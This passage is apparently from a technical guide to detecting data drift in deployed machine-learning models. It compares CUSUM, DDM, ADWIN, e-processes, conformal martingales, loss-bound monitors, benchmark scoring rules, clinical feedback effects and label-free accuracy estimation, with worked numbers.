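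The threshold of ln 1,000 guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000 cases. To see why, imagine a gambler who stakes a new pound on every case and leaves all the earlier stakes in play. Each error doubles every stake, and each correct answer cuts it to 8/9 of its value. If the error rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the bets are fair and the gambler's total winnings equal, on average, the number of pounds staked. CUSUM tracks the logarithm of the most valuable stake and raises an alarm when that stake reaches 1,000 pounds. The gambler then holds at least 1,000 pounds, so must on average have staked at least that many, one per case. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) proves a general version of this result.

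The argument also works if the true error rate is below 10%, since the bets then lose money on average. It fails if the rate was 11% all along, or if one error makes the next more likely.

An average can also hide early alarms. If a detector raised an alarm at the first case in half of all runs and at case 2,000 in the rest, its average run length would be about 1,000. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, therefore also want a limit on early alarms. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves such a limit for a related method, which adds up all the gambler's pounds instead of tracking the best one. With a threshold of A, the chance of a false alarm within m cases is at most m/A. The best pound is never worth more than the total, so the limit also applies to CUSUM.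 With a threshold of 1,000 pounds, the chance of a false alarm in the first 100 cases is at most 10%.

The guarantee of 1,000 is very conservative for this CUSUM, because its true average run length is roughly 37,000 cases by a standard approximation. A threshold of about 3.4 would reduce that to 1,000 and cut the delay to about 60 cases. Shin and colleagues warn that the general threshold can be too strict for CUSUM, but setting a lower one requires a reliable model of the data before the change, or a long history of that data.

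### Smaller changes and stricter thresholds

The delay is approximately the threshold divided by the average gain per case. The table applies this formula to a model whose error rate starts at 10%, with a separate CUSUM for each new rate.

| Error rate after the change | Average gain per case | Delay at threshold ln 1,000 | Delay at ln 10,000 | Delay at ln 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.154 | 45 | 60 | 75 |
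| 20% | 0.044 | 156 | 207 | 259 |
| 15% | 0.012 | 565 | 753 | 941 |
| 12% | 0.002 | 3,290 | 4,380 | 5,480 |

Strengthening the guarantee against false alarms adds relatively little delay. For a rise to 20%, a guarantee ten times as strong adds about 52 cases. The size of the change affects the delay much more. Halving the rise from 10 percentage points to 5 makes the delay 3.6 times as long, and detecting a rise of 2 points takes thousands of labels.

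The table's figures also hold only if the operator guessed the new error rate correctly. The score of the CUSUM for 20% rises on average only when the true rate is above 14.5%. If the rate rises to 12%, the score still falls by about 0.02 per case on average, and any alarm is mostly due to chance. The operator can guard against this by running several CUSUMs for different rates. Shin and colleagues show that the average of such detectors, each on the betting scale, keeps the same guarantee.

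### Abrupt, gradual and recurring drift

The calculations so far assume an abrupt change. If the error rate instead rises steadily from 10% to 20% over 2,500 cases, the CUSUM for 20% does not tend to rise until the rate passes 14.5%, after about 1,130 cases, so the delay is typically over 1,000 cases instead of 156. The extra harm grows less than the delay does, because the early part of a gradual drift adds few errors. In those 1,130 cases the model makes about 26 more errors than it would have without the drift, compared with 16 in the 156 cases after the abrupt change.

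Recurring drift is a change that later reverses, such as a seasonal one. A period of high error may end before the detector can raise an alarm. If the error rate is 20% for 100 cases and then returns to 10%, the score rises by about 4.4, which is not enough to reach the threshold, and the next 120 normal cases cancel the increase. Several such periods may therefore pass before one triggers an alarm.

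If a longer spell raises an alarm and the operator retrains the model and resets the reference data, the return to normal looks like another drift. An operator who kept the old model can avoid a second retraining if they can recognize the old conditions. Oda's monitor, which compares stretches of data with one another, recognized returning conditions on INSECTS, a benchmark of sensor recordings of flying insects at changing temperatures. Three of the six segments had almost the same relation between inputs and labels, which matched the benchmark's temperature cycle.

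### DDM and ADWIN

CUSUM requires the error rate before the drift and a guess at the rate after it. Two widely used detectors instead use the stream to estimate the quantities they require.

Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced DDM, the drift detection method, in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004). After each case i, DDM computes the error rate so far, p_i, and its standard error, s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i). Whenever p_i + s_i reaches a new low, DDM stores the two values as p_min and s_min. It issues a warning when p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 2s_min, and declares drift at p_min + 3s_min. The model then relearns from the cases that arrived since the warning.

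Because p_i averages over every case since the last reset, a long stable period makes DDM slower to detect drift. If the error rate is 10% for 1,000 cases and then jumps to 20%, DDM declares drift after about 240 more cases. If the stable period lasts 10,000 cases, DDM needs about 640.

A lucky start causes the opposite problem. A model with a true error rate of 10% has an 8% chance of making no more than one error in its first 40 cases. If it does, p_min + 3s_min is at most 9.9%, and DDM will declare drift when the error rate returns to normal. This helps explain the false alarms in 80% of Oda's unchanging streams. The original paper reported no alarms on a set of census records that should have been stable, but a single data set is little evidence of how often false alarms occur. Its evidence that DDM helps a model recover is stronger. On an artificial stream whose rule changed twice, a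 decision tree ended with an error rate of 1.6% with DDM and 26.5% without it.

Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced ADWIN (adaptive windowing) in 2007. It keeps a variable-length window of recent results, splits it at many points into an older and a newer part, and compares their averages. If two averages differ by more than chance would explain, ADWIN raises an alarm and drops the older part. The difference it tolerates shrinks as both parts grow, so a long stable history makes it more sensitive. However, its main setting limits the chance of a false alarm at each step, and, as with the daily tests, these chances add up over a long stream.

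### Guarantees that hold at every look

An e-process is a measure of evidence that an analyst may check at any time without losing its guarantee. If nothing has changed, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the analyst stops, like the value of a single pound in the betting argument. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1/20, or 5%. In Patra and Jha's simulation of 100 looks, an e-value procedure of this type gave false positives in 2.2% of studies, compared with 37.6% for repeated p-values.

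This guarantee is different from an average run length. If a detector has less than a 100% chance of ever raising a false alarm, its average run length is infinite, because some runs never end. A detector with a finite average run length is therefore certain to raise a false alarm eventually. A bank might accept that if it can tolerate an occasional wasted investigation. A limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm suits cases where a single one would be very harmful.

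E-processes can also work without a known error rate or an assumed form of distribution. Shin and colleagues applied a detector built from them to the Cleveland Cavaliers' winning and losing margins in basketball. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the team's average was initially −1 or worse, and they tested for a rise above +1. Set to an average run length of at least 1,000 games, the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team. The same approach can put a running bound on a model's average loss.

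A conformal martingale removes even these assumptions about the original distribution. It requires only that the order of the cases carries no information while nothing changes. An analyst chooses a score that measures how unusual a case is, and then:

1. Finds the share of cases so far, including the new one, whose scores are lower, with ties broken at random. This share is the conformal p-value. Without drift, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.
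2. Bets that they will not be spread evenly. A betting function multiplies the current capital by more than 1 for some p-values and less than 1 for others, with an average of exactly 1.
3. Raises an alarm when the capital reaches a threshold such as 20.

*Retrain or not retrain* (2021) applied three such martingales to the Wine Quality data set to decide when to retrain a model. The martingales began to rise sharply soon after the data distribution changed, and they reached about 10⁷⁰. They grew fastest when they used scores from the type of model that lost the most accuracy after the change.

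A simple conformal martingale reacts slowly if the change comes late. Fair bets keep the average capital at 1, but a few very lucky runs account for most of that average, and in a typical run the capital shrinks. With the bets from the CUSUM example and no reset, a pound typically loses so much over 1,000 stable cases that it then needs about 890 cases at the 20% error rate to reach 20 pounds, while a fresh pound needs about 67. The reaction is also slow because cases from after the change no longer look unusual once many of them have joined the comparison pool.

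Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the delay of the older method can grow in proportion to the time before the change. Their remedy is to start a new bet at every case, as CUSUM in effect does, and combine the results. Giving the bets starting weights that add up to 1 limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, and giving each bet a weight of 1 guarantees an average run length. In the second version, for a long average run length γ, the delay approaches:

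ln γ / KL

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution is from the old one. In the CUSUM example, KL is the gain of 0.044 per case. The method's delay therefore approaches that of a CUSUM that is given both distributions, and the researchers prove that no method can do better in the limit.

In their simulations, the restarted method was up to about 350 times as fast as the original. But the simulated shift was large, 1.2 standard deviations in the mean of a normal variable, and each time of change was tested on 50 streams. The biggest speedups came when the change happened latest in the stream, which is where the original method performs worst.

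In Oda's tests, a monitor based on e-processes raised no false alarms but was slower than repeated testing. The paper reports a 20% longer delay in one place and, for clear changes, a delay 1.8 to 2.6 times as long in another. For borderline changes, repeated testing reached a decision in 63% of runs, but those decisions were split almost evenly between the two possible responses, while the e-process monitor did not commit to either.

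### How benchmarks score detectors

To score a detector, researchers need to know when drift happened and which alarms to credit to it. Two benchmarks published in 2026 credit alarms using a detection window, a period after the change in which an alarm counts as correct.

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, from June, compares 14 detectors, most of which monitor a model's errors, on seven real data sets. The researchers shuffled the records to remove any existing drift, then inserted one artificial change at a random point. They repeated this 50 times for each data set and type of change. An alarm had to come within 500 to 2,500 cases of the end of the change, depending on the data set. They tuned each detector on the data sets it was not being scored on.

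The table gives results for one type of change, in which all cases of one class gradually take the label of another. Precision is the share of alarms that fell inside the window, and recall is the share of drifts detected. The last row is calculated from the benchmark's window lengths and shows the results for a detector that raises alarms on a fixed schedule without using the data.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
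|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| STEPD | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| ABCD, monitoring errors | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| GMA | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| CUSUM | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| DDM | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| ADWIN | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| ABCD, monitoring inputs | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Alarms at regular intervals | 0.11 | 1.00 |

The windows cover about 11% of an average stream, so alarms at regular intervals would be right about 11% of the time and, if frequent enough, would catch every drift. GMA's perfect recall is therefore not evidence that it detects drift well. SEED and STEPD, which compare recent results with earlier ones, had higher precision than alarms at regular intervals would, but more than three-quarters of their alarms were still false. Precision also depends on how rare drift is, because with only one change per stream, even a good detector has many more opportunities to raise a false alarm than a correct one.

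CUSUM's poor result is consistent with the theory. Shin and colleagues note that its worst average delay is the shortest possible for a given average run length when the distributions before and after the change are both known. The benchmark ran a generic version, without knowledge of either distribution, on a model that kept learning throughout the stream.

Detector performance in the benchmark also depended on the type of change. The version of ABCD that monitors inputs scored zero in the table because the inputs did not change. When the researchers abruptly reordered the input features instead, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.98, the highest of any detector. Most detectors did worse on gradual drift than on abrupt drift.

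*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, November 2026) argues that scoring rules can determine how detectors rank. One issue is how to count repeated alarms. Suppose a detector raises ten alarms inside the window and ten outside it. If every alarm in the window counts as correct, as in the June benchmark's basic measures, precision is 50%. Iovine and colleagues count the first as a true detection and ignore the other nine as repeats, so ten of the remaining 11 alarms are false and precision is about 9%. The June benchmark offers a recall measure that counts each drift once, but no corresponding precision measure.

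Average delays can also mislead because both benchmarks calculate them only from the drifts a detector caught. In one of Iovine and colleagues' tests, DDM had the shortest average delay of three detectors, at 358 cases, but missed 80% of the drifts. ADWIN averaged 405 cases and missed 30%. So that a detector doesn't gain by missing difficult drifts, the researchers multiply three numbers: the share of drifts detected, the share of alarms that were not false, and 1 minus the average delay as a fraction of the window. A detector that catches 80% of drifts, with half of its alarms false and an average delay of 40% of the window, scores 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

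Results also depend on the model whose errors the detector monitors. On the same artificial stream, DDM raised a false alarm about every 238,000 cases with one model and every 1,400 with another. On a common summary score, it ranked first of three detectors with the first model and last with the second. Iovine and colleagues therefore fed ten detectors the errors of a simple standard model, in nine configurations on 16 data sets. No detector was best on every measure. ADWIN ranked highest for drifts detected but was prone to false alarms, while DDM and Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, raised few false alarms but were slow to detect drift.

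Page–Hinkley had a competitive overall score in the November benchmark but ranked among the worst in the June one. The two benchmarks used different models, and the November one kept every detector at its default settings. Neither ranking is a safe guide to which detector will work best on another system. The June benchmark also assumes that labels arrive immediately, which is realistic for few of the systems described so far.

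### A comparison at matched false-alarm rates

A detector can look fast simply because it raises alarms often. In September 2026, Oda tried to set each detector so that it raised no false alarms on unchanging streams, then compared the detectors on different streams. These test streams were of four types, each with 20,000 artificial cases and ten random versions. In two types, SEA and STAGGER, the rule linking inputs to labels changed halfway through. In the third, only the inputs changed, and in the fourth, nothing changed.

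DDM raised false alarms at every setting Oda tried. Page–Hinkley could be set to raise none, but then it missed every SEA change, and ADWIN missed 60% of them. D3, a classifier that separates old inputs from new ones, raised no false alarms and detected the change in inputs after 1,000 cases. But it missed every SEA and STAGGER change, since these did not alter the inputs.

Oda's own monitor trains two classifiers to separate old cases from new, one using only the inputs and the other using the labels as well. If the labels help to tell old from new, the relation between inputs and labels has changed. The monitor detected all 30 changes, correctly identified the type of each, and raised no false alarms in 40 runs. It took 500 to 1,650 cases to detect a change, while DDM at its default settings took 21 to 660.

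These results come from a single author testing his own method on artificial streams with abrupt changes. The samples are also small. With no false alarms in 40 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 9%. ADWIN's 60% is six misses in ten runs, so its true miss rate could be anywhere between 26% and 88%. Matching false-alarm rates on one set of streams also does not always carry over to another. Oda set WATCH, a monitor based on conformal martingales, to raise no false alarms on one set of unchanging streams, but it then raised false alarms on two of five new ones.

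## Deciding whether a change is harmful when outcomes are known

Many real changes do no damage, so even if a detector never raises a false alarm, its operator must still decide whether each change is harmful. When the lender's applicants switched from the branch to a phone app, the inputs changed but the model stayed as accurate as before. Drift is harmful if it raises the model's expected loss by more than a tolerance the operator set in advance, whether or not it has hurt anyone yet. Once labels arrive, the operator can test for this directly.

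### Tracking loss instead of drift

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a monitor should raise an alarm only when expected loss has risen by a meaningful amount. Needless alarms cause delay and expense, and the type of drift does not show whether it is harmful. In one of their simulations, two classes overlap and only their proportions change, which is called label shift. When class 1 makes up 25% of cases, the best possible classifier is wrong 12.7% of the time. If class 1 then grows to 75% of cases, the same classifier's error rate rises to 26%, but if class 1 shrinks to 10%, the error rate falls to 8.7%. A test for label shift could detect both changes, even though the model becomes more accurate when class 1 shrinks.

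They also tried a conformal martingale, the betting detector from the previous section, on data of this kind. In one set of runs, class 1 rose in small steps from 10% to 45% of cases, which did little harm. In another, it rose from 50% to 85%, which did a lot. The detector behaved similarly in both, even though its scores used the labels. When the harmful mix was present from the start, the detector found nothing because the stream never changed. It would also miss the harm if a model were deployed on a population unlike its test data, and only a comparison with the original loss would reveal it.

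One good reason to monitor inputs as well is that changes in them can be seen sooner. The lender can see at once that its applicants are younger, but it waits three months to learn whether they default. Seeing the change early is useful only if the change turns out to matter, however. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) lists as an unsolved problem when to update a model whose inputs have changed but whose performance has not.

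The other reason is to find out why a model's performance changed. Davis and colleagues describe a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. Its team tracked the number needed to screen, which is how many patients the model flags for each one who has the outcome. The monthly median was 19 in the first year and 136 from February 2021. The hospital had begun to apply the model to a much broader group of patients, and the median within the original group was only 22. Retraining would have been an odd first response, because the hospital had to decide whether screening the broader group was worth the effort. It could only recognize that this was the decision to make by checking which patients were being scored.

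### An alarm based on two bounds

The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas has three steps:

1. Before deployment, measure the model's average loss on labelled cases that developers kept out of the fitting. Add a margin for sampling error to get U, an upper bound on the original expected loss.
2. After each new label, compute the average loss since deployment and subtract a margin to get L_t, a lower bound on the running average of the expected loss.
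3. Raise an alarm if L_t > U + ε, where ε is the tolerance.

The lower bound has to hold at all steps simultaneously, because bounds that are each valid only at a single step would eventually produce a false alarm, just as computing a fresh p-value every day does. Statisticians call a series of such bounds a confidence sequence, and can build one from the betting arguments described earlier. Suppose the operator allows a 5% chance that U is too low and a 5% chance that L_t is ever too high. A false alarm requires at least one of these errors, so the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most 10%.

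The margins also determine which changes the monitor can detect. Suppose the lender's model had an error rate of 9% on 1,000 validation cases. For a sample of that size, the margin in the researchers' simulations was about 2.5 percentage points, which would put U at 11.5%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the monitor raises an alarm only if the lower bound exceeds 16.5%. If the true error rate rises to 15%, the 6-point increase is harmful by the lender's own definition, but the monitor will almost certainly never raise an alarm, because a valid lower bound stays below the true rate no matter how many labels arrive. With 10,000 validation cases, the margin would shrink to about 0.8 points and the threshold would drop to 14.8%, so the monitor would eventually raise an alarm.

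An operator can also use a relative tolerance, such as a 20% increase in loss, or a fixed floor, such as 80% accuracy. The method works for any kind of drift if the loss has a known maximum and the cases are independent. It also works when labels arrive late or in batches.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on altered images of handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. The alterations included blur, zigzag lines and moving the digit within the frame. Only moving the digit was consistently harmful, although it is arguably the mildest alteration to a human eye. In a similar test on small color photographs with three levels of fog, only the thickest fog consistently triggered an alarm. A sensitive test on the pixels could have flagged the harmless alterations too.

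### Adding machine-made labels

True labels are often scarce because a person has to supply them. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, therefore combine a few true labels with many from a second model. At each step they estimate the deployed model's loss as:

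Estimate = η × A + (B − η × C)

A is the average loss on unlabelled cases, scored against machine-made labels. B and C are average losses on the same labelled cases, with B scored against the true labels and C against machine-made labels. The weight η sets how much the estimate relies on the second model. If η is 1, A is 12%, B is 20% and C is 15%, the estimate is 12% + 20% − 15% = 17%.

The labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution, so A and C are equal on average and cancel out. The estimate is therefore unbiased however poor the machine-made labels are. Poor labels make the estimate noisier, so the method adjusts η as it goes, using only data from earlier steps. When η is zero, the method reduces to the labels-only method.

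The benefit depends on how closely the loss under machine-made labels follows the true loss. With one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step and the best η, a correlation of 0.8 reduces the variance of the estimate to 40% of its value with true labels alone, while a correlation of 0.3 reduces it only to 92%. However, the combined estimate can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and allowing for this wider range increases the margin. Zhang and colleagues show that a weak labelling model can therefore make detection slower than it would be with true labels alone.

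The methods were compared on a small language model that answers questions and on an image classifier. The first test added questions that the model could not answer, and the second gradually added noise to the images.

| Test | True loss passes the limit | Alarm with machine-made labels added | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |
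| Image classifier | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |

The new method shortened the delay between the true loss passing the limit and the alarm by 12% in the first test and 20% in the second. A method that used no labels raised no alarm during the image test. Each step supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases, so in the language-model test the operator would have needed about 500 true labels instead of 530, a modest saving that required thousands of machine-made labels.

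The permitted probability of ever raising a false alarm was 25%, which is high. If the true rate were at this limit, a hospital with four such monitors could expect one of them to raise a false alarm at some point. In separate runs of the language-model test without harmful drift, the false-alarm rate stayed below its target.

Better labelling models gave earlier alarms. The average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest of five models and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. When the researchers fixed η at 1 instead of adjusting it, the weakest model's alarm came at step 528, barely earlier than with true labels alone. Stronger labelling models than GPT-4.1 now exist, and perfect machine-made labels would reduce the variance to 6%. The deployed model can also label its own cases. In an image test that scored its predicted probabilities, this brought the alarm forward from about step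 790 to 760.

### Why a running average is slow

The unanswerable questions in the language-model test began at step 200, so the new method's alarm came about 300 steps after the trouble started. Part of that wait was unavoidable for either method, because both track the average loss since deployment, and a long period of good performance holds that average down. If the loss rises by Δ after n clean steps, then k steps later the running average has risen by:

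Δ × k / (n + k)

After 1,000 clean steps, a rise of 0.10 must last 1,000 steps to lift the average by 0.05, and after 10,000 clean steps it must last 10,000. The lower bound crosses the threshold even later. A temporary problem may go undetected. If the rise lasts for 500 steps after 1,000 clean ones, the average goes up by only 0.033.

Zhang and colleagues defend the running average by saying they want to detect persistent deterioration rather than momentary lapses. A lender can also read it as the extra loss per application over the model's whole life. But for a patient whom the model will assess tomorrow, the relevant measure is the current loss.

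Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test whether the current loss exceeds a fixed limit by betting that it does. Suppose the limit is an error rate of 10%, and the monitor raises an alarm when the capital has grown tenfold. The bets are fair when the error rate is exactly 10%, so, as with the e-processes described earlier, the chance of ever raising an alarm while the error rate stays within the limit is at most 10%.

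In practice the method sets the size of each bet from past losses, and bets nothing while their average is below the limit. A long history of low losses therefore still delays detection. If the limit is 10% and the error rate jumps from 5% to 20% after 1,000 cases, the average over the whole history does not pass the limit until about 500 cases later. An average over the latest 50 cases passes it after about 17 cases. Timans and colleagues use such a sliding window, but warn that a short one can react to chance variation and raise more false alarms.

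They tested the method on a stream of images with a growing share of outliers, on satellite photographs from successive years, and on sensor readings from a ship's gas turbine as it wore out. In all three tests, it had the shortest detection delays of the methods with a false-alarm guarantee. A raw running average was often faster but raised too many false alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method differs from this baseline because it puts bounds around the average to limit false alarms.

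*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) removes the dependence on history by computing two bounds on the loss at each new case: an upper bound from the first case forward and a lower bound from the newest case backward. The detector raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound. If there is enough clean data to estimate the original loss, the limit on the average delay is the same whether the change comes at case 1,000 or case 100,000. With forward bounds alone, the limit grows roughly with the square root of the time before the change.

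The guarantee is weaker, however, because it covers only the average run length, meaning the average number of cases before a false alarm. That average is at least about 500 if each set of bounds has a 0.1% chance of error. The version for harmful drift also tests for any rise in loss, so an operator would have to add a tolerance for small increases.

| Method | What it tests | False-alarm guarantee | Effect of a long clean history |
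|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds on the running average | Average loss since deployment | Limited chance of ever raising one | Longer delay |
| Bets against a fixed limit | Loss at each step | Limited chance of ever raising one | Longer delay, which a sliding window reduces |
| Forward and backward bounds | Whether loss has risen at some point | Minimum average run length | No increase in the limit on average delay |

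The choice between the two guarantees depends, as before, on how much harm a single false alarm would do.

### Choosing a tolerance that matters

All of these methods leave the operator to choose the tolerance. Davis and colleagues point out that drift detectors test for statistically significant changes, and that hospitals have little guidance on which changes are clinically important. An operator can start by comparing costs. Suppose a lender decides 10,000 applications a month and loses $500 on an average wrong decision. Each extra percentage point of error then costs $50,000 a month. If an investigation and a new model cost $100,000, fixing a rise of 5 points pays for itself in under two weeks, and fixing a rise of 1 point takes two months. A tolerance of 5 points therefore looks too generous for this lender. But a tolerance of 1 point would mean little with 1,000 validation cases, because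 the margin of error on the original loss is already 2.5 points.

The loss should also reflect how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the earlier example where fraudsters change their methods and the model catches 40% of fraud instead of 80%, its error rate rises from 11% to 15%, which is within a tolerance of 5 percentage points. If a missed fraud counts as 1 and a wrongly flagged payment as 0.05, the average loss rises from 0.0245 to 0.0645. That is a 163% increase, well above a relative tolerance of, say, 50%. Podkopaev and Ramdas include weighted losses of this kind in their method.

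Errors can cancel out in a summary statistic. Hospitals often check calibration with the ratio of observed to expected events. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of complications for each of 100 patients and a 30% risk for each of another 100, and 15 patients in the first group and 25 in the second have complications. The model predicted 40 complications in total and 40 occurred, so the ratio is 1, even though the model underestimated the first group's risk and overestimated the second's.

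An overall average can hide a failing subgroup in the same way. If the lender's model falls from 75% to 55% accuracy on group B, the one in five applicants with short credit histories, overall accuracy drops by only 4 points, from 91% to 87%. A monitor of overall accuracy with a tolerance of 5 points should not raise an alarm, even though the model is now little better than a coin toss for group B.

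A separate monitor for B would measure a rise of 20 points. According to Shekhar and Ramdas, detection delay is roughly proportional to the variance of the loss divided by the square of the rise. By this rule, a monitor on B alone would detect the change more than twice as fast as an overall monitor with no tolerance, even though B supplies only a fifth of the labels and its losses vary more. For much smaller groups or smaller changes, the shortage of labels can outweigh this advantage. Davis and colleagues call an uneven decline across groups "fairness drift" and say hospitals still need guidance on when it should lead them to suspend a tool.

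### When the model changes the outcome

In medicine, a useful prediction often prevents the outcome that later serves as the label for checking it. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of a complication without treatment, and treatment halves that risk. If doctors treat 20 of them, about 36 complications occur. If doctors come to trust the model and treat 80, only about 24 occur. The patients' untreated risk has not changed and the model still predicts it correctly, but compared with the recorded outcomes, the model now overestimates risk by two-thirds.

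Davis and colleagues encountered this ambiguity at Vanderbilt with a model that predicts whether patients will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. In the last year of their data, readmissions may have been falling relative to the predictions. Either better care or worse calibration of the model could explain this, and the ratio of observed to predicted readmissions is not enough to tell which.

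Monitoring only untreated patients excludes outcomes that treatment altered, but the error rate among them can rise or fall just because doctors' trust in the model changes. Doctors tend to treat the patients with the highest predicted risk, so the untreated are mostly low-risk, and the mix shifts as trust changes. Analysts can correct for this by giving more weight to untreated patients who were likely to receive treatment, but they would need to know each patient's probability of treatment, which also changes with trust.

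Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, compare like with like instead. Among untreated patients with the same predicted risk, they test whether complications have become more or less frequent, using a form of CUSUM. They prove that this works under either of two conditions:

- **No hidden reasons for treatment.** Among patients with the same predicted risk, and the same values of any other recorded factors that the monitor takes into account, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment.
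- **A constant bias.** Doctors may act on signs that nobody records, so that untreated patients are healthier than others with the same predicted risk, but the difference stays the same over time. If 30% of all patients at some predicted risk would have a complication without treatment, and 24% of the untreated do, a later rise to 40% and 34% still shows the correct change of 10 points.

The second condition is a weaker assumption, but it can easily fail. Doctors who notice that a model is failing may start to rely more on their own judgment, which changes the bias just when it must stay constant for the monitor to work. In a simulation where the model deteriorated and the bias changed at the same time, the new bias partly masked the deterioration, and the monitor's power to detect it fell by 30%.

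Too much trust in a model can also delay alarms. Feng and colleagues simulated doctors who treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. If the model's errors grew mainly among high-risk patients, alarms came much later than when doctors ignored the model, because nearly all the patients who would have revealed the problem had been treated. If the errors grew equally at both ends of the risk scale, trust made little difference to the timing.

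The researchers also applied the method to records from the University of California, San Francisco, simulating the use of a model that predicts nausea after surgery. They started monitoring in mid-December 2019 and allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm. The alarm came in late 2020, but the chart had started to climb in May, so the delay was probably around half a year. They suggest three possible causes: a change in how the hospital gave anti-nausea drugs, a different mix of surgical patients during the pandemic, and the effects of the virus on patients' health. The change in drug use may also have altered which patients went untreated. If it did so for reasons missing from the records, the alarm could have occurred even if the model had not deteriorated.

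When the researchers instead retrained the model after every 10 observations, its calibration triggered no alarm. Its AUROC, which had dropped to 0.59 early in the pandemic, recovered to 0.63. However, the researchers needed separate data for retraining and monitoring, so they did not start monitoring this version until October 2020 and could not have caught a problem in May.

When doctors treat nearly all high-risk patients, any analysis of the untreated will have little data on that group. Feng and colleagues mention that better data could come from withholding the model's advice for randomly chosen patients, where this is ethical. Doctors would still treat some of these patients, but the model's prediction would not influence which ones. Withholding the advice is harder to justify when the model is more effective.

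## Estimating errors before outcomes are known

An operator who must wait months for labels can try to estimate the model's errors from the new inputs and the model's outputs, which are available immediately. Several methods do this, but each relies on an assumption about the drift that the same data cannot confirm.

### Why inputs and outputs are not enough

The lender could be in either of two situations. In the first, nothing has changed and the model is right for 91% of applicants. In the second, rising living costs have reduced its accuracy to 79%, as in the earlier worked example. The applications and predictions are the same in both situations, so any method that uses only these must give the same accuracy estimate in both. An estimate of 91% would be 12 points too high in the second situation. The best compromise, 85%, would be off by 6 points in either. More applications would not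 help, because they would also look the same in both situations.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this limit in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even if an analyst perfectly knows the old distribution of inputs and labels and the new distribution of inputs, they can work out an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy only if some assumption about the drift leaves exactly one possible P(Y|X) for the new data. So no single method works for every kind of drift.

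The fraud model shows how much depends on the assumption. Suppose, for simplicity, that each payment's record contains a single yes-or-no attribute, and the model flags the payments where it is "yes". As before, 10% of payments are fraudulent, the model flags 80% of those and 10% of genuine ones, and its accuracy is 89%. The share of flagged payments then falls from 17% to 11.4%, which has at least three possible explanations.

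| What changed | Fraud rate | Share of fraud caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: payments with the attribute became rarer | 7.5% | 72% | 91.8% |
| Label shift: fraud became rarer | 2% | 80% | 89.8% |
| Concept drift: fraudsters changed their methods | 10% | 24% | 83.4% |

An analyst who assumes either of the first two explanations will conclude that the model has improved, but if the third is true, the model is missing three-quarters of all fraud.

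Under covariate shift, the analyst can reuse old labels. When only the lender's mix of applicants changes, weighting the old accuracy on groups A and B by their new shares gives the correct figure, 85%. With many variables, the analyst uses importance weighting, which weights each old case by how much more common its input has become. This method assumes that P(Y|X) has not changed, an assumption that Leest and colleagues observe is common among methods for estimating performance without labels. It also requires that every kind of new input occurred in the old data, because the lender has no old cases to weight for a type of applicant it has never seen.

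### Estimates from the model's own confidence

A model's confidence in a prediction is the probability it assigns to the answer it chose. Suppose the lender's model gives four applicants default probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40% and 90%, and predicts default above 50%. Its confidences are 90%, 80%, 60% and 90%, so the estimated accuracy is their average, 80%. The same default probabilities give an estimate of recall. They add up to 1.6 expected defaults, and the one applicant the model flagged accounts for 0.9 of them, so estimated recall is 0.9/1.6, or 56%.

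These estimates are correct on average if the probabilities are calibrated on the new data. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), on monitoring safety classifiers, proves this separately for each predicted class and warns that calibration fitted to labels from one period may not hold after the traffic changes. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) simulated covariate shift in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* and found that average confidence beat more complex estimators in many cases, although the ranking depended heavily on the case. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025) offer a version for tabular data that adapts to covariate shift in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*.

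The method fails under concept drift. When living costs rise, the lender's model returns the same probabilities as before, so average confidence stays at 91% while accuracy drops to 79%. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) reports that calibration-based estimates were less accurate in preliminary experiments on real data with concept drift.

Neural networks are also often overconfident. When Garg and colleagues applied a network to satellite photographs that differed from its training data, the gap between its average confidence and its true accuracy was 34 percentage points. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the network's raw scores by a constant fitted on validation data, reduced the gap to 13 points.

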